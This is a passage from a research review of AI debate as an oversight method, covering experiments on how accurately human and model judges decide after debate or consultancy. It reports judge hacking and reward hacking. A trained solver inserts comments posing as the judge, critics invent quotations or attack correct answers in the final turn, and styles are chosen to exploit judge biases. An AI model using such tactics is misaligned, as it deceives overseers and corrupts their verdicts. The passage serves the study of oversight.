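Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of the 66 studies that support the braking system has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 17 are wrong and the majority disappears is about 1 in 5,000. If either all 66 used the same faulty sensor data or none did, the chance is 10%. The stability condition guarantees only that the chance is no higher than 39%. Even an overseer who had judged every study correctly would not know which figure to use.

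## Do people judge more accurately after a debate?

The theorems about debate treat human judgement as correct by definition, so we cannot learn from them how well real people judge a debate. Since 2022, several research groups have measured this by giving a person a question with one right and one wrong answer, having two debaters argue for the two answers, and counting how often the person picks the right one. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Some groups found that debate made no difference to accuracy, while others found large gains.

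### Debates about a story

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read a story, wrote a short argument for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and chose up to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

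The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. They could always open the story. For some questions they also saw quotations supporting each answer, and for others they saw the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

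This was a weak test of debate because neither writer saw the other's argument, so nobody pointed out the mistakes in the false one. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments. People still answered about as accurately without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 after changing several things at once. Their judges could not read the story themselves, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Debaters could quote the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations for the judges. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them came from New York University's debating team. Some sessions used the language model GPT-4 in place of the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were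 always people.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Human consultant | 74% | 40% | about 12% |
| Debate by GPT-4 | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 80% | 13% | 26% |

In a debate the two error rates are equal, because a judge who accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one. (The 12% is an estimate that assumes human consultants argued for the right answer in exactly half the sessions.) With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, almost entirely because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Some questions had disputable answers, so the researchers estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

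If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is moderate. The comparison was also imperfect because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun, the participants changed over that period, and six of the 19 participants were members of the research team.

With GPT-4, debate had no clear advantage. The model debated poorly. It quoted about a third as much text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, perhaps because it lied too clumsily to be believed. Michael and colleagues thought their instructions to the model might partly explain its poor performance.

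A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters and found a large gain. People picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which supports the idea that skill in debate helps the honest side more, at least for the debaters tested. A debater trained for longer might find ways to exploit a judge that these debaters missed.

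### How much of this is due to the quotations?

Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. A genuine quotation lets a judge check a claim without trusting either debater. Quotations may also explain part of the contrast with the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could already look at the story. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that Khan's judges could not read the story but could question the debaters.

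Quotations don't fully explain debate's advantage. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants had quoted an average of 5.8% of the story by the end of a session, compared with 3.5% in a debate, yet judges were less accurate after consultancies. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the evidence that a dishonest debater leaves out.

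The large gains therefore come from a situation that suits debate, where a short passage from a hidden text can settle the dispute. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that such experiments are a limited test, because future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents.

One experiment did involve a gap in skill. In 2024, Rein had language models debate about computer code before judges with no coding experience, and the findings were mostly negative, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The paper also cites Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If that is right, a debate about the sixty-page signalling derivation might help the railway engineer but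 not a passenger.

The debates were also far looser than the protocols in the theory, so the experiments don't test the theorems. Debaters wrote ordinary prose, chose what to discuss, and didn't have to narrow the dispute to one step that a person could check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of this looser format.

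### People who already have an opinion

In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judge, the judge began with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. By contrast, an overseer usually already has some view, which may be wrong.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters or the consultant, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

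| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The overall figures come from 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The final ten-point difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference among sceptics could be. The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general views can't have misled them much about these particular claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate overcomes false beliefs.

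People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy, but still not well. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Somebody who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than people did after debate and better than they did after consultancy.

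Carro and colleagues set a harder test in 2026, using ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. Each person first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three rounds, and the person chose again.

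The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so judges had to weigh one assertion against another. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

The experiments involved 507 people, but only 92 were in the main debate condition. Of these, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after it. In the consultancy condition, 41 of 80 people chose it beforehand and 39 afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

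### How good is 57.6%?

With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is statistically significant mainly because people started at only 41%. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to begin with the wrong general belief, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. If all 92 people had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

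People did learn something from the debates, but not enough for anyone to rely on their judgments. Of the 38 people who started out right, only four gave up the true statement, whereas about 19 would have if they had chosen by coin toss. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true statement. Accuracy among those who began with the wrong general belief rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing.

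A correct verdict on a question with two possible answers is also weak evidence that the judge understood the dispute. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that research on oversight has mostly counted correct verdicts and paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its actual flaw. A judge might reject the story about exploratory research because they trusted the other debater's tone, and their verdict would still count as correct.

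Another weakness of the experiment is that no subject expert checked the statements, which Carro and colleagues wrote themselves from reliable sources. This probably matters little for a question like whether Concorde flew, but more for questions that depend on finer distinctions.

### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

Accuracy can rise because people correct wrong answers or because they keep right ones. We can use the published figures from both experiments to calculate the two effects separately.

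| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did, but fewer people gave up a correct answer because of a false argument. The effect was strongest among people who were right but unsure. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about 12% of them abandoned the right answer after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy.

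Consultancy corrected many mistakes, even though half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, because a truthful consultant with no opponent was very persuasive. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant was right and the person had started out wrong, the person changed their mind in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). In debates, where people also heard the case for the wrong answer, only 45% of those who were initially wrong changed their minds. An opponent makes it harder to persuade people of the truth as well as of a falsehood.

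### An adviser who is wrong half the time

These comparisons depend on a consultant who argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, but a real AI system is often right far more than half the time.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people ended up right in about 84% of the sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of those with a lying one. If people reacted the same way to a consultant who was right with frequency *p*, their accuracy would be 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 70% accuracy that people achieved after debates when *p* is above about 70%. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86%.

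Above those levels, an overseer who wanted as many correct verdicts as possible should choose the single adviser over the debate, and would do even better by accepting the adviser's answers without reading them. But debate had the lower false acceptance rate. People accepted the wrong answer in 30% of Rahman and colleagues' debates, compared with 63% of the sessions with a lying consultant. The debate would therefore be the better choice for the railway engineer, who most needs to avoid approving a dangerous scheme, even if the AI were usually right.

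The calculation assumes that people would be as wary of a usually reliable adviser as of one they know may be lying. They would probably defer more to the reliable adviser, which would make them more accurate when it was right but also lead them to accept even more of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any oversight method with simply deferring to the model. Most of the debate experiments don't allow this comparison, because people have no reason to defer to an adviser who is right only half the time.

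### Several judges

Carro and colleagues found that people were most accurate when their verdicts were combined. The researchers used data they already had to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority choice. The group members never met or voted together. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to the verdicts of more confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

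Simple probability explains most of the benefit. The researchers drew the groups from people who were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 59%, this is about 63%, close to the 62.5% the researchers found.

Voting reduces random mistakes but strengthens those that most of the judges share. By the same formula, if each person is right only 44% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse. Groups in which most people began with the wrong general belief reached only 42% accuracy after the debate, compared with 83% for the others.

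Discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

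Before the discussion, however, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Of the people who had read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. An overseer could use confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look. High confidence does not guarantee a correct verdict, since even in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

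### People and weaker models

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models that were weaker than the debaters. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

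The contrast with people was sharper when the instructions gave a model a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, whereas people with false beliefs had improved by 24 percentage points. When the instructions gave it a true belief, it improved slightly, so in both cases the debate seemed to push it further towards its initial belief. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, improved from 4% to 20% when given false beliefs.

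A belief written into a model's instructions is not quite the same as a belief a person holds. Carro and colleagues told each model to answer from an assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model that stuck to the false answer might simply have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view.

Using several models as judges did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. When agreement was optional, outnumbered copies gave in more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%). Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did better, improving from 58% to 64% as they discussed the debate. Those judges also had different assigned personalities,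 so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personalities helped.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. People didn't know much about mirror-image molecules, while most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less to learn. People benefited from the debates and weaker models mostly didn't, but people were less accurate than GPT-5.2 afterwards (58% against 90%). Rahman and colleagues likewise found that model judges with human-like personalities were more accurate after a debate than people were (78.5% against 70.1%).

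## Can a debater or adviser win by exploiting the judge's biases?

Training by debate rewards an AI for persuading the judge, whether or not its argument is correct. People make some mistakes predictably, and an AI that learned to trigger them could win with a false answer. Researchers call winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors *judge hacking*. An adviser with no opponent can do it too.

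### Style in debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether style could sway people who judged debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a high-school football star goes missing. The first debater accuses his mother, who has locked him up at home because she thinks football is dangerous, and the second accuses the player himself. Each side set out facts, made its case and replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

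The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's case in a style that targets a known bias. People tend to stay close to the first information they receive (anchoring), mistake length for quality, overlook logical fallacies, and mistake technical language for expertise. Each style appeared equally often on the true side and the false side. Each of 369 people read one of the 68 debates (four plain and 64 altered), without seeing the story, and said who they thought the culprit was.

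| Bias the style targets | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooking fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Trust in technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 8.6 points means the side using the style would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. No single style had a statistically significant effect, because few people saw each one. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that style matters, but doesn't show which style matters most.

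Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. Debates chosen this way may sway people more than the same styles usually would. But training also reinforces whatever persuades an AI's judge, so the selection resembles the situation that worries researchers.

The design also put debate at a disadvantage. The researchers reused the other side's speeches from the plain debate unchanged, so the opponent never answered the altered argument. In a real exchange, the opponent could point out a fallacy or explain that some jargon meant nothing, which is the protection debate is supposed to offer.

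On average, people judged these debates little better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues take this gap as evidence that speaking order matters. However, they kept the same order in every version of a story, so they were comparing one pair of stories with another, and one pair may have been harder to judge.

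People who notice the style may be less swayed by it. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they answered questions about bias after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected an argument has a reason to call it biased.

### Knowing the AI's answer in advance

An AI can benefit from a judge's bias without adopting any special style. Recchia and colleagues point out that a debate judge would ideally start out neutral and not know which side the AI favours. But an overseer usually knows or can guess the AI's answer, and may then look for reasons to believe it.

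A reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment suggests that people succeeded partly by answering the exam questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The main evidence is that people did best on these questions when they asked the model nothing. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one.

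Suppose a person using this strategy knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions, and the AI gets 70% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. The person alone would score about 65 by guessing the rest, and the AI alone would score 70. If the person answers the 30 questions and copies the AI on the other 70, the score is 30 + 49 = 79. The person beats the AI without examining any of its arguments, but accepts all 21 of its errors on the questions they couldn't answer.

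The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on questions about long stories, where people did better with the model than the model did alone, even though they couldn't have known the answers beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues also tested two ways to make people less deferential. In one experiment, half of the 192 participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups could be chance, but those who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison,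 so it needs repeating.

People had much more time in a second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

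People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. One person who accepted a wrong medical answer said that nothing they had found specifically disputed it.

A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the AI is right about 75 of 100 questions, and people find an apparent contradiction for 10 of the 25 wrong answers and 10 of the 75 right ones. In the 80 cases with no apparent contradiction, the answer is right 65 times, so confidence should rise from 75% to 81%. In the 20 cases with an apparent contradiction, it should fall to 50%. Averaged over the 25 wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 69%, but in the experiment it rose. Either people misread what they found, as Recchia and colleagues believe, or they initially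 trusted GPT-4 less than its record justified.

The lists may have failed because they were poor. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the lists' suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people, who researched the questions without AI help, were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm.

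### What training adds

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use. An AI in training could find such styles by trial and error, because whatever the judge approves earns reward. Wen and colleagues had already shown that training an AI on human approval can make people accept more wrong answers.

Bowkis and colleagues explain that this kind of pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers would catch 90 of the 100 mistakes an AI makes. If training penalises the mistakes they catch until the AI stops making them, the AI becomes more accurate, but the reviewers catch none of the 10 mistakes that remain. The AI could also learn new mistakes that earn approval.

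In theory, an opponent solves this problem by pointing out mistakes the judge would miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that a model judge became more accurate when its debaters had been trained to win, although an earlier attempt had not shown a significant gain. Each debater argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, so the experiment did not test whether debate teaches an AI to choose right answers.

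Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did test that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the right answers and stayed the same throughout. In the comparison condition, an AI called Alice wrote a solution, and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate condition, a second AI, Bob, wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share. A third condition rewarded Alice from the answer key, to show what was achievable.

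| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy rose by only two points, and Kenton and colleagues think what happened after the peak is more important. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. This matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

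Without an opponent, Alice used crude tricks, such as inserting comments into her solutions in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate condition, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

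Part of the benefit may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate condition to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. These changes can't easily explain why Alice's peak accuracy was higher with Bob, but that difference is small.

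### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the two sides balanced.

Even with the limit, Bob was not honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

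The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, even though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with less reassuring results. With a weak judge, the solver's accuracy rose further with a critic than without one, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly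 rejected correct solutions.

The solver could keep improving because training compares its solutions with one another. If a judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects almost every solution, but the right ones still earn five times as much reward on average. Rejecting so many right solutions may be acceptable if developers want debate only for training and will later use the solver alone, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide about one particular answer. An adviser who exploits the judge raises the false acceptance rate, while a critic who does so raises the false rejection rate, so the railway engineer would refuse safe schemes as well as dangerous ones.

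The two groups explain the critic's behaviour differently. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only for rejection and let it speak last. Both rules also applied in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge stayed reliable, so they can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training and had little room to reason. Kenton and colleagues' word limits and stronger judge may also have helped keep their judge reliable. Wells and colleagues saw the same trend with a stronger judge, but it was slower and milder. They reported results for only one training run per condition, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

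It is unclear whether the critic has to adapt during training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. More rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, but improving the critic along with the solver had no measurable advantage over keeping the critic fixed. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

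An opponent may help mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by finding the decisive error. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reused Irving and colleagues' digit game with a fixed judge. A more capable AI led the judge to worse verdicts when it worked alone, but not when it faced an opponent. However, debate did barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on several random selections of pixels.

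### Making judges harder to exploit

The most direct evidence is for word limits, but so far it comes only from tests with model judges. A 150-word limit may also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error. Other format changes failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

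Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic whose objection the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either change, and they expect that fixing one loophole may only expose subtler ones.

People can also look for inconsistencies. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, each of 192 people had one case in which the model's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them still ended up with the right answer. Of those 72, 40 had got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different replies, or done both. For another 20, the model had simply switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that deceives skilfully or is consistently wrong.

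Judges may do better if they focus on evidence that is hard to explain away. In the story of the missing football player, his mother says he left his packed lunch at home, but the lunch is in his school locker. Of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling other people to do the same might not help them as much, because those who did so unprompted may already have been better judges.

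Liu and colleagues also suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. They note that similar procedures have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, though, because a checklist that ignores a common bias could lead every judge to the same mistake.

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. A jury can outvote a member who falls for a trick, but voting also strengthens any bias that most jurors share.

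Based on the result of Liu and colleagues, if nine judges are each 59% likely to favour the side with the altered style and otherwise decide independently, a majority will favour that side about 70% of the time. Voting therefore increases that side's advantage over an even chance from 9 percentage points to about 20.

A jury adds little if its members tend to be wrong about the same questions, even if they share no bias in one direction. If the errors of *K* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average vote is only as steady as the average vote of *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above two.

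Model judges can share most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five best judges from a group of small language models and tested how well every possible jury of three could tell whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. A more varied jury might do better, but we could choose the ideal one only if we already knew which questions each judge gets wrong.

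## Does adversarial argument beat cooperation or answering alone?

A debate needs two capable AIs and gives the overseer two arguments to read instead of one. It is worth using only if the overseer judges better with it than with a simpler method, such as answering alone, hearing one adviser, or letting the AIs settle their differences first. Nearly all the studies that compare these methods directly use language models as judges, so their results may not hold for people. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and language models, the people improved but most of the models did not.

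### Debate against a judge working alone

The largest comparison, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used models far weaker than today's. Researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate or advise on 128 questions from each of nine collections, with four models as judges. For three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

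The model judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine tasks. When the article was hidden, three of the four judges also did better with a debate than when answering alone, but all four did best when they could read the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse with debate when it judged copies of itself. Debate therefore improved reliably on answering alone only when the debaters could pass on information that the judge lacked, as in the experiments where people judged debates about hidden stories.

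The researchers suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates. They also tested letting the AI argue for the answer it preferred, which is closer to practice. A single adviser was about as convincing to the model judges when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second AI opposed the first one's answer, the judges caught many more errors but also rejected somewhat more correct answers. The single adviser still led to more correct verdicts overall if the article was hidden, but the two methods were about equal if it was not.

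### Is consultancy a fair yardstick?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that it proves little when debate beats consultancy. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the result shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

If the adviser could choose which answer to argue for, judges would do well by deferring to it. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

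They propose the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. It equals log *t* − log *u*, where *t* is the judge's probability for the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *u* is the judge's probability for the false answer after an AI has argued for that. If *t* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the AI argues, *t* and *u* are both 1 and the difference is zero.

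The experiment used a version based on squared errors, which equals 2(*t* − *u*) and runs from −2 to 2. The judge was the small model GPT-4o-mini, and the questions were 100 school arithmetic problems.

| Method | Score with a model judge |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

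The judge did much worse with consultancy than with no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, although the consultants' instructions were also worded differently. The judge did only slightly better with debate than alone, and we can't learn much about harder problems from one judge's results on 100 easy ones.

The measure ranks debate and consultancy in the same order as accuracy did in the earlier comparisons. It is based on the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and when a consultant argues for each answer equally often, accuracy is 50% plus half that gap. The measure matters more when the AI chooses its own side, because accuracy then also depends on how often the AI is right.

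### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided the artificial consultant. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate condition, another copy of the model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so neither side had information to reveal.

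They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed some of the correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer or only summarised what the others had said.

| Strong model | Model judge | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
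| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while their false rejection rate stayed about the same.

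Two conditions separated these pairings from the others. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the criticism as a claim to check. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case where the critic helped in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The problem was to build a tree with *n* points, a branching diagram in which every point except the root hangs from another point. For each point, you count that point and all the points below it, and the counts have to add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached by hanging all the other points directly from the root. The proposer's program ruled out only totals smaller than *n*.

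Without a critic, the judge tested the program on the examples supplied with the problem and accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum total and gave a case that broke the program. With three points and a total of 3, the program would try to build a tree, although the total can't be less than 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case and rejected the program.

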